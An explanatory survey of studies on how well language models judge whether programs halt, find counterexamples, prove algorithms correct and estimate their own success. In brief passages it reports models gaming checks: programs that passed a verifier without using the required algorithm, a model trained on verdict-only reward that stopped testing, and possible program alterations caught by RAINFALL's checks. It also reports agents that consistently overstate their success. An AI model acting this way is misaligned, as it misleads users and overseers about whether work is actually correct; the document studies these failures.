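Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for every program and scored them in two ways. The first method picks one answer at random. The second picks ten and ignores any that say "unknown". If the remaining answers all agree, it uses their verdict. Otherwise, the combined answer is "unknown".

| Model or tool | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", ten answers |
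|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind only PROTON. The highest possible score was 4,079.

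Qwen3-32B gained the most among the reasoning models, going from 225 to 2,895. Under the competition's scoring, one wrong "halts" cancels the points from 16 right ones, and answering "unknown" to everything scores 0. The model's single answers did only slightly better than that, despite respectable F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.78.

Qwen3-32B answered "unknown" only 2% of the time, yet its ten samples disagreed on 23% of the programs. A single answer therefore gives almost no hint that the next one might be the opposite. It is safer to ask a model like this several times in separate conversations and treat any disagreement as "unknown". Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

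Abstaining lowered F1 for programs that can run forever from 0.78 to 0.59 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.96 to 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's F1 fell by only 0.01, because its answers for the same program rarely conflicted.

The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. The competition gives its four subcategories equal weight, although one has 34 programs and another has about 1,800. Under its formula, wrongly answering that a program halts loses roughly 550 points in the small subcategory and 10 in the large one. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 72 points and trails PROTON by 165, so a single program in the small subcategory could reverse either lead. The models also ran on much more expensive hardware than the tools and answered ten times, while the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

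The score is also a weak measure of how well a model judges programs that can run forever. The scoring formula and the maximum score imply that roughly 3,500 of the 4,079 points are for recognising programs that halt. A model that recognised every halting program and answered "unknown" for the rest would score about the same as GPT-5.

### Long programs, short programs and quick answers

All the models did worse on longer programs. The programs GPT-5 correctly judged to halt averaged 4,422 tokens, and those it wrongly judged to halt averaged 13,492. On the longer two-thirds of the programs, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen3-32B with single answers, mainly because GPT-4o often answered "unknown". Sultan and colleagues treat length as a rough measure of difficulty and do not claim that it causes the errors.

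Accuracy also varied with the kind of program. GPT-5 failed on about 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once. In most of those failures, it judged that a program that halts could run forever. It made almost no mistakes in the groups that test loops, arrays and recursion, where a function calls itself. That is encouraging for anyone who asks a model whether an ordinary sorting or searching routine halts.

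*CWM* reports an easier test called HaltEval-prelim. It has 230 small Python programs, half of which halt on every input. Another model, Llama 3 70B, translated them from C programs in SV-COMP and a second public collection, and people checked that the translation hadn't changed whether each program always halts. If a model judged that a program could run forever, it also had to give an input that makes it do so.

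On small programs, CWM and Qwen3-32B both got about 94% right when they could reason at length. When they had to answer at once, CWM got 37% and Qwen3-32B 49%, both below the 50% they would have got by always answering "halts". Scores below 50% are possible because a correct guess of "can run forever" counts only if the model also gives a suitable input. Prompting the models to think step by step, without the long reasoning they had learned in training, raised the scores only to 55% and 68%.

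The scoring is slightly lenient because it accepts the named input if the program is still running after five seconds. For the loop at the start of this section, an input of one trillion would pass, although the loop halts on it.

*CWM* also warns that real software contains hundreds or thousands of halting loops for every one that can run forever. Suppose one loop in a thousand can run forever, and a model judges 94% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 61 of every thousand loops, and only about one of those would be a real fault. A programmer would soon stop reading the model's warnings unless each came with evidence that was quick to check.

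### The gap between verdict and proof

In the study of C programs, the models often gave correct verdicts without such evidence. UAutomizer, which can check witnesses as well as produce them, accepted a witness for 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" verdicts, 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 30.6% of CWM's, 27.3% of GPT-4o's and 24.8% of Qwen3-32B's.

Most of the rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs that did not describe a possible infinite run. A model could understand why a program loops and still get the format wrong, since it has to write out a graph with numbered states, line numbers and copied source code. But simple formatting errors were rare. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B made them about 5% of the time, and CWM about 25%.

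One of CWM's rejected witnesses concerns this program, shown here in Python.

```python
while i < 0:
    if i != -5:
        i = i + 1
```

If i starts at −5 or below, it climbs to −5 and stays there, so the loop never ends. CWM stated this condition correctly when asked. But its graph showed the program repeating the step `i = i + 1` forever, which is impossible because i would eventually reach −5 or 0. A valid graph has to repeat the step that does nothing. The graph format exposed CWM's mistake but did not force it.

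Sultan and colleagues tested the objection by asking the model for a logical condition on the inputs, such as "i ≤ −5", instead of a graph. People wrote the correct conditions for 40 short programs that can run forever, and a constraint solver checked whether the model's condition was equivalent to the human-written one.

| Model | Condition, first try | Graph, first try | Condition, three tries | Graph, three tries |
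|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 80% | 96% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 77% | 94% | 83% |
| CWM | 82% | 75% | 96% | 83% |

The simpler format raised scores by 7 or 8 points on the first try and by 11 to 13 points with three tries, so the objection is partly right. But the format cannot explain most of the gap. With the same format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph for 80% of these short programs but for only about 40% of all the programs that can run forever.

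The test was also stricter than a user would be about the conditions under which a program runs forever. CWM once answered "i = 0" for a loop that runs forever whenever i starts between −5 and 5. The test counted this answer as wrong because it was incomplete, but one such value is enough to show that the program has a fault.

However, all 40 programs had at most two inputs, and the prompt that asked for conditions revealed that the program could run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-try score fell to 77% on another 40 programs that had products and squares of variables. Nobody has compared the two formats on long programs, where writing out a graph takes the most work. The 41% is also probably a little low, because the researchers used only one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

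SV-COMP publishes its programs and their correct verdicts, so the models may have memorised the answers. The conditions were not available to memorise, because people wrote them for the study. Performance on the conditions is therefore better evidence about memorisation than the decline with length, which you would also expect if models remembered short programs best.

### Ranking functions that a verifier checks

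The study of C programs required no evidence for a "halts" verdict. The natural evidence is a ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues built RAINFALL, a system in which a model proposes a ranking function and a verifier accepts it or sends it back (*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, October 2026).

One example of why termination can be hard to prove is a loop that repeats two steps while x is above 0: subtract y from x, then add 1 to y. If x starts at 3 and y at −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. The loop always halts, but x can rise before it falls, so x alone is not a ranking function, which must fall on every pass.

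No formula of the form ax + by + c works either. Its value falls by ay − b at each step. If a is not 0, that amount is zero or negative for some values of y. If a is 0, the value depends only on y. To fall at each step, it must decrease as y grows, so it becomes negative for large y even if x is still above 0.

The solution is a ranking function with two phases, −y and then x. At first −y falls by 1 at every step. Once y is positive, x falls at every step until the loop ends.

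RAINFALL marks four places in the program where the model may add code. There the model records the ranking function's value before and after each step, and asserts that the value falls, that it is not negative when a step begins, and that the loop has ended if the value becomes negative.

1. *Is the program unchanged?* A model might replace "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x", which is easier to prove and useless.
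2. *Are the assertions complete?* A model might forget to require that x falls in the second phase.
3. *Are the assertions true?* UAutomizer tries to prove them for every input.

If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to six attempts in all. Suppose it proposes −y and then x − 2. At x = 1 and y = 1 both values are −1, but the loop still has a step to run. UAutomizer reports this input, and the model can correct x − 2 to x.

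Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs that halt, taken from two public collections that partly overlap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, it proved that 333 (93%) of them halt. PROTON 2.1, the 2026 winner, proved 311, and UAutomizer on its own proved 283. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346.

The system found proofs for 302 programs (84%) on its first attempt, which is the fairest guide to what a user would get by asking once. A second attempt brought the total to 321. On a subset of 170 programs, the full system found proofs for 161, and a version that told the model its answer had failed, but not why, found proofs for 155.

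Many of the failures had little to do with misunderstanding the loop. On the same 170 programs, the checks caught 3 altered programs, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and 5 false ones. The incomplete sets were not checked further, so some may also have been false. Of the nine programs still unproved, three had a valid ranking function that UAutomizer took more than the usual 60 seconds to confirm.

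The choice of model made some difference. GPT-5.5 proved 163 of the 170 programs, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 160 and Qwen-Plus 138. PROTON's own one-billion-parameter model, trained specifically for the task, proved 11.

The 84% and GPT-5's 41% come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that models have learned to back up their verdicts. The 84% comes from newer models, on programs with only one loop each, and the task was to prove that a program halts rather than that it doesn't. RAINFALL was also tested only on programs that halt, so these results cannot show how often a model would wrongly claim that a faulty loop halts. That matters less with the checks in place, because a false ranking function should fail the third one. The method still assumes that numbers do not overflow. Li and colleagues leave overflow to separate tools, but it can change the verdict, as the first loop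 in this section shows.

### Loops that models write themselves

None of these programs came from the model that judged them. People wrote the C programs, and a different model translated the Python ones, so the results may not apply when a model judges loops it has just written.

There is little direct evidence on how reliably language models judge whether the programs they write halt. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors in code from seven models, but it covers only programs that failed to compile or crashed. It leaves timeouts, which would include endless loops, to future work.

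The best indirect evidence comes from systems in which a model must prove its own code correct. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs with loops and give, for each loop, a quantity that falls at every step. They checked the proofs with a constraint solver and the proof language Lean. For a loop that sums the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers, GPT-5 gave n − i, where i is the number of terms added so far.

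The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 74% of the tasks in the Verina benchmark, with 16 parallel runs of up to 32 rounds each. That figure includes a few tasks where the right response was to prove that the specification could not be met. Every successful program had to come with a proof that its loops end. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model can be right that its program halts and still fail to prove that the answer is correct. Gloeckle and colleagues do not separate these cases from failures to prove termination.

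Proving that a recursive function halts takes the same kind of argument, which must show that each call works on something smaller. Models in *WybeCoder* verified an in-place heapsort but made only partial progress on a recursive quicksort. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) compares a model with a person on one function, written for a problem about a crooked election. Lean would not accept the function without proofs that two recursive parts of it halt. A person took ten hours to write it. Claude Sonnet also completed it, within a limit of 25 rounds, but one function is too little evidence to generalize from.

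The most recent results are much stronger. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, published in November 2026, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 turn published algorithms into verified programs. The models wrote the proofs, including the quantities that prove termination, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked them. They completed proofs for 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs, including some notoriously intricate ones. Only one algorithm they tried remained unfinished. People approved each specification and stepped in when the work stalled, and some proofs took months.

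A current model can usually find a termination argument for a well-known algorithm, given a verifier and enough time. But Wesselink and colleagues chose algorithms that were probably in the models' training data, and they do not report how many termination arguments Dafny rejected along the way. Nobody has yet measured how often a model is correct when it invents an algorithm and claims without proof that it halts.

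## Judging correctness: finding counterexamples and proving an algorithm right

A cashier who wants to hand over as few coins as possible might always take the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left. This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never revises a choice. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 with three coins (4 + 1 + 1), but two are enough (3 + 3).

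The argument for the greedy rule sounds reasonable but relies on the false assumption that a smaller amount always needs fewer coins. If that were true, taking the largest coin would always be the best choice, because it leaves the smallest amount still to pay. But paying 2 takes two coins, while paying 3 takes only one. Someone who misses this mistake can still see that the rule fails by testing it on the input 6.

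A few tests could easily miss the fault, because the greedy rule gives the best answer for every amount except 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. A programmer who tried 5, 8, 12 and 100 would see it pass every time.

### Counterexamples, proofs and tests

With coins worth 1, 5 and 10, the greedy rule is always right. The payment with the fewest coins never includes five 1s, because a 5 could replace them, or two 5s, because a 10 could. Its coins below 10 therefore add up to at most 9, so it uses as many 10s as fit, as the greedy rule does. The same reasoning shows that it then uses as many 5s as fit in the remainder.

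This proof fails at the replacement step for coins worth 1, 3 and 4. The only way to replace 3 + 3 with coins that include a 4 is to use 4 + 1 + 1, which takes three coins instead of two. A failed proof attempt often points to a counterexample in this way.

As with termination, one input can show that an algorithm is wrong, but showing that it is right takes a proof, and a faulty proof can look as convincing as the argument about smaller amounts. Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a valid proof or a serious search for counterexamples. The test suite's author usually chose the inputs before seeing the program, while someone searching for a counterexample can target that program's weak points.

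Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeHacker* that the tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection of contest problems, rejected only 76% to 78% of wrong programs, while those in an improved version rejected 84% to 86%. They then had a model read individual programs, test guesses about their weak points and write inputs to break them. Adding these inputs raised the rejection rate to 96%. The model appears to have aimed its inputs at wrong programs from the same collection, so they would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

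The stricter tests also exposed faults in model-written programs. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its passing programs were wrong. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its passing programs were wrong. Passing programs seem more likely to be wrong when they come from a weaker model.

Tests written without a particular program in mind still miss many wrong programs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) reports that tests from the best automatic methods rejected only 60% of a deliberately varied set of wrong programs.

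### Breaking programs that people got wrong

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could find counterexamples to wrong algorithms. They started with 647 problems from 2024 and early 2025 on the contest site Codeforces, then dropped 92 that were too easy and 152 that needed special grading, for instance because they had several acceptable answers.

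For each of the remaining 403 problems, they picked one human-written program that gave a wrong answer, preferring subtle mistakes. They gave top priority to programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found an input that made them fail. Among the rest, they favored programs that had passed more tests before failing or had an expert author.

Two further filters removed unsuitable programs. One removed 58 that failed within a minute on random inputs generated without looking at the program. The other removed another 21 that contained traps planted by their authors. That left 324 programs, half of which had passed at least 17 tests before failing.

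The models received the problem and an incorrect program, and had to write a short script that prints an input on which the program fails. A validator checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules, and the software then ran both the incorrect program and a correct one on it. The counterexample counted if the outputs differed. For the greedy rule, a script that printed the coins 1, 3 and 4 and the target 6 would succeed.

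| Model | Could solve (estimate) | Refuted | Refuted when shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the test, could apparently solve nearly half the problems but found counterexamples to fewer than one in ten of the wrong programs. Letting it run code up to ten times before answering did not help.

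Sinha and colleagues estimated the solving figures from contest ratings instead of having the models solve the problems. They used the standard Elo formula, which gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + 10^((p − r)/400)), where p is the problem's rating and r is the model's. With a rating of 2130, o3-mini would have a 50% chance on a problem rated 2130 and a 9% chance on one rated 2530.

The gap also looks larger than it is because the researchers chose wrong programs that were hard to break but did not choose problems that were equally hard to solve. Removing programs that random inputs could break explains only part of the gap, because even if o3-mini had also broken all 58 of those, its rate would still have been below 25%. The preference for programs that had passed many tests probably contributed too, but nobody has measured by how much.

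### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an algorithm might naturally seem easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it. Much AI research depends on this expectation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that work on models that improve or correct themselves implicitly assumes that they verify better than they generate.

Judging an algorithm is only partly like checking a sudoku. Once someone suggests the input 6, it is easy to check that it breaks the greedy rule, but finding that input requires a search. Confirming that an algorithm is correct requires a proof, because you can't see at a glance that a program is right, as you can with a completed sudoku grid.

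A model that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with the program under test, which helps, but it still has to choose an input on which the two differ. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its success rate by less than one percentage point, so lacking the right algorithm was not its main difficulty.

Checking an algorithm against a slow but simple one often gets round this. For the coin problem, a program can try every combination of coins for each amount up to 20 and compare the results with the greedy rule, which exposes the fault almost at once. Sinha and colleagues asked models to do this with random inputs. On average, 35% of the searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong. When the software compared against a known correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, higher than any reasoning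 model achieved. At least for that model, part of the problem was the lack of a reliable solution to compare against.

Repairing a program can also be harder than writing a new one. In *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026), three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, solved more problems from scratch than by repairing people's faulty programs, even when the faulty program was close to a working version.

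The 2025 results are good evidence that a model can solve problems well without being good at finding faults. They are weaker evidence that checking is harder in general, because the programs were unusually hard to break and the model had to produce a counterexample rather than just a verdict.

### Later models find far more faults

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. One set has 479 programs with overt faults, which the site's standard tests expose. The other has 1,046 programs with covert faults, which passed those tests but failed on an input that another user found later. People wrote the programs, and some fail by running too slowly rather than by giving a wrong answer.

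| Model | Problems solved | Overt faults exposed | Covert faults exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 31% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 12% | 9% |

All these models exposed faults more often than they solved problems, the reverse of the 2025 result. These rates are not directly comparable either, because the 672 problems to solve included contest problems that had no faulty program in the test, and about half of the 672 were as hard as the last problem of an International Olympiad in Informatics.

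With repeated attempts, Gemini 3 Pro exposed 93 of 100 sampled covert faults. The site could pick out the inputs that worked because it had a reference solution for every problem. Someone with a new algorithm and no reference solution would have no quick way to tell which of the suggested counterexamples were real.

Xu and colleagues also had models search for faults in 5,060 programs that had passed every available test and had no known fault. Given many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found inputs that broke more than 10% of them, or over 500 programs. The sample favoured problems where users had often found faults before, so the share among all programs that pass every available test is probably lower.

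By October 2026, single attempts had become much better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same two sets of faulty programs. Claude Opus 4.8 exposed 77% of the overt faults and 67% of the covert ones without running any code, and the best scores of any model were 79% and 77%. The two studies seem comparable, because GPT-OSS-120B got nearly the same results in both.

The wide gap in 2025 between solving problems and refuting faulty programs has therefore mostly closed for the strongest models. The best one refuted 77% of the programs with covert faults, so even if it could solve every problem behind them, its gap would be 23 points, compared with 40 for o3-mini. The闭est match to these programs in the older test is the group that had passed all the initial tests, of which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 refuted about 4%. The problems are different, but that is unlikely to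 explain a rise from 4% to 77%.

Reasoning before answering accounts for much of the improvement. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 found counterexamples to 65% of the wrong programs with reasoning on and 24% with it off. Training also helps. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements succeeded on its first try 49.8% of the time, about twice the rate of the best earlier model in the comparison.

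### When the program might be right

Every program in these refutation tests was wrong. A user who asks whether an algorithm works doesn't know in advance if it has a fault. A model that called every program wrong would never miss a fault, but it would also reject every correct program.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a second test from 900 programs for 39 problems in the USA Computing Olympiad's 2026 contests. A third of the programs were correct, so a model that always answered "wrong" would be right 67% of the time. Five language models and five people wrote the programs, but the main results do not show how well each model judged its own.

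A verdict alone can be misleading. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B judged 88% of the programs with covert faults to be wrong, but it found an input that made the program fail for only 11% of them. On the harder olympiad problems, where some programs were correct, it got 65% of the verdicts right, slightly worse than always answering "wrong".

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the same harder problems, with 82% of verdicts right and breaking inputs for 88% of the wrong programs. But it must have rejected at least 28% of the correct programs, compared with at least 11% for the best-scoring model on these problems. There were 420 wrong programs and 210 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 broke about 368 of the wrong ones and gave about 519 right verdicts in total, so it can have accepted at most 151 of the correct ones.

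A strong model's claim that a program is wrong therefore deserves much more trust when it comes with an input that anyone can run to check it. A verdict that the program is correct has no such support and is far from certain. Opus 4.8 accepted 24% of the programs with covert faults.

Deng and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can teach it to stop testing the programs it judges. In a trial run, they trained a model this way on programs of which 85% were wrong. It went from running code about five times per program to less than once, and its verdicts on a separate set of programs stayed at 56% to 58% correct. They then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on finding an input that actually made it fail. The share of wrong programs for which the model found such an input rose from 41% to 63%.

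### Knowing the purpose but missing the edge cases

Counterexamples are hard to find partly because a reader can understand what a program is for without noticing where it goes wrong. Someone who describes the greedy rule as "paying an amount with the fewest coins" states its purpose correctly but repeats the mistake of assuming that the rule always achieves it.

*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) tested this difference on 60 Python functions from existing benchmarks. Each function came with one question about its purpose, the role of a variable, or the function's behaviour in an edge case, such as an empty list or a rarely used branch.

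| Model | Purpose | Role of a variable | Edge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 85% | 80% | 65% |

Both models did best on questions about purpose and worst on questions about edge cases. Harder functions do not explain this, because the three kinds of question were spread almost evenly over simple and complex code. But with only 20 questions of each kind, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's lead on the purpose questions, 19 right answers against 16, could be luck. Both models are also old and far weaker than current ones. The study makes the pattern plausible but does not show how large the differences are today.

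The models did worst when they had to follow a program exactly. On a larger set of 300 functions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 predicted the output correctly for 94% of the simplest functions and 53% of the most complex. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in ten newer models. On more complex code, their accuracy fell by an average of 36% when predicting a function's output and 49% when predicting which branches it takes. A fluent and accurate summary of an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that the model has checked the unusual inputs.

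### Proving that an algorithm is close to optimal

Finding the shortest route for a robot that must visit many places and return home can take far too long. Researchers often use an *approximation algorithm* instead, which is fast and guarantees an answer at most α times the minimum, where α is the *approximation ratio*. For coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the greedy coin rule has a ratio of at least 1.5, since it uses three coins to make 6 when two are enough.

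In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) collected 34 such algorithms from 11 published papers. They gave models each problem and its algorithm, and asked for the ratio and a proof. They removed the names of well-known problems and algorithms because a familiar name could lead a model to reproduce a memorised proof.

Their simplest illustration is Christofides' algorithm for the shortest round trip through a set of points, which has a ratio of 3/2.

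1. Connect all the points with the cheapest possible network. This costs no more than the best round trip, because removing one link from the round trip also leaves all the points connected.
2. Some points now have an odd number of links. Join these in pairs as cheaply as possible. The best round trip can be split into two ways of pairing them, so the cheaper one costs at most half of it.
3. Every point now has an even number of links, so a single walk can use each link exactly once. Skip any point that the walk has already visited.

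The total is at most 1.5 times the best possible total. Skipping points is guaranteed not to increase the total only if a direct route is never longer than a detour, which is true of distances on a map but not of air fares. A proof that omits this condition reaches the right ratio through an invalid step.

The models attempted each proof with and without two kinds of help: the correct ratio and a set of *lemmas* from the published proof. Lemmas are intermediate results, such as the two cost limits above. The table shows how many of the 34 proofs succeeded.

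| Model | No help | Lemmas | Ratio | Lemmas and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Without help, the best model succeeded on 26% of the tasks. Providing lemmas raised the best result to 44% and the total across the four models from 21 proofs to 48. Giving the models the ratio helped less, even though they no longer had to find it. A general template for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on its own.

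The most common mistake was an unsupported inference, where the conclusion does not follow from the reason given. Yang and colleagues counted 160 of these in the proofs written without help or a template. They also counted 106 cases where a model ignored or contradicted a condition of the problem, and 61 where it added an assumption. Reversed inequalities, which a quick check might catch, occurred only 17 times.

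With lemmas, unsupported inferences fell to 136 and ignored conditions to 82. The researchers describe this as a dramatic improvement, but the lemmas also helped models complete more proofs, which left fewer failed proofs in which to find mistakes. If the counts cover only failed proofs, as the description of the method suggests, each failed proof contained on average about as many unsupported inferences as before. Some models applied a lemma without checking that its conditions held.

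The lemmas also reveal much of the answer, since choosing the right intermediate results is often the hardest step in a proof. Nobody has such a list for a newly invented algorithm, so the scores without help better indicate how models of late 2025 and early 2026 would do on one. Even those scores are approximate, because there were only 34 tasks and GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, graded the proofs against the published ones, with people checking the quality of its grading.

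Machine-checked proofs remove the need for such a grader. However, *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models had much more difficulty producing these proofs when correctness depended on global properties of an algorithm. Some models also wrote programs that passed the verifier but did not use the algorithm they were told to use.

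## How confident models are in their own code, and how often it works

Most code comes without a machine-checked proof, so the user has only the model's own estimate of whether the program works and perhaps a few tests. The estimate helps only if it is lower for programs that fail than for programs that work.

Kaddour and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent tried to repair a login service and failed. The estimated chance of success was 72% before any code was written, 78% partway through, and 92% once the agent had finished. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs still put it at 85%.

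### Where the number comes from

Spiess and colleagues combined the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens it wrote into a single score, either by averaging them or by multiplying them. If a function has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the average is 99% and the product is 37%. With 300 such tokens, the average is still 99% but the product is 5%. The product therefore gives longer programs lower scores, even if every token was equally predictable.

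A model's average token confidence can hide an error, because one wrong token, such as "<" where the program needs "≤", can ruin a program but hardly changes an average over hundreds of tokens. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeLlama's average token confidence was 0.962 for correct programs and 0.956 for incorrect ones. For the least confident tenth of the tokens, the figures were 0.703 and 0.651. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 for the average and 0.68 for the least confident tokens. Using the least confident tokens helped even less for the other two models in the comparison.

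A simpler method is to ask the model, before or after it writes the code, for the percentage chance that the code is correct. A variant used after the code is written asks whether it is correct and takes the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as its confidence.

Another method is to run the model several times and check how often the results agree, as with the repeated verdicts on termination. However, *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which ran coding agents five times on each task, warns that an agent can return the same wrong repair every time. Judging correctness by agreement would then give that repair the highest confidence.

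### The first measurements

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now long out of date. The models wrote short functions, completed single lines and repaired one-line bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token-probability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

GPT-3.5 had the two largest calibration errors, one from overconfidence and the other from underconfidence. On one set of repairs, its average token probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73. Only 19% of the repairs worked, so the average must have been around 90%. On a set of short Python problems, the product of its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.71. It solved 72% of those problems, so the product must have been close to zero almost every time.

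Asking models for a percentage confidence after they finished the code worked no better. Spiess and colleagues tried this on 13 combinations of model and data set, and the skill score was negative every time. A negative score means that the model's usual success rate would have been a better estimate than the percentages it gave.

### Predictions made before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks and, separately, to attempt each one. They switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before making its prediction.

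Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to improve too, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so a model that programs better does not necessarily predict its own success better.

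In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 for a working program and cost $1 for a failure, so it was worth taking if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

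All the models still predicted success more than half the time after seeing their earlier results. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs it was offered and made a profit, although its AUROC did not improve. Declining jobs at random would have earned it nothing, so its estimates must already have contained some useful information about which jobs to avoid. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but fell short of the best possible because the estimates were too high.

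*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports a similar test on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server or fixing a program. The three models predicted their success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weights model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence | Success, harder set | Overconfidence |
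|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2 is clearly the best calibrated of the three, but partly because it succeeds more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. Always predicting its average success rate of 72.8% would have scored slightly better, at 0.20, so by this measure its estimates for individual tasks added no information.

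Models were better at choosing among finished attempts than at predicting success beforehand. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task in the easier set and had each model pick the one most likely to have worked. Picking at random would succeed on 42.0% of tasks, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would succeed on 85.0%. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded on 64.6% and Qwen3.5-9B's on 54.2%. When judging a finished attempt, a model can use the error messages and test output in its record, which don't exist beforehand. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts at one task successful when only one was.

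### One hundred changes to real software

The most detailed study of frontier models is by Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026). They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to existing software, averaging 107 lines in four files. The confidence estimates came from a separate agent built on the same model. This agent could read the code but not run it.

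| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

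After reading the finished code, the agents overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. Arguably worse, the AUROC figures show that they gave working and broken changes nearly the same scores, so a user could not have avoided the problem by accepting only the changes with the highest estimates.

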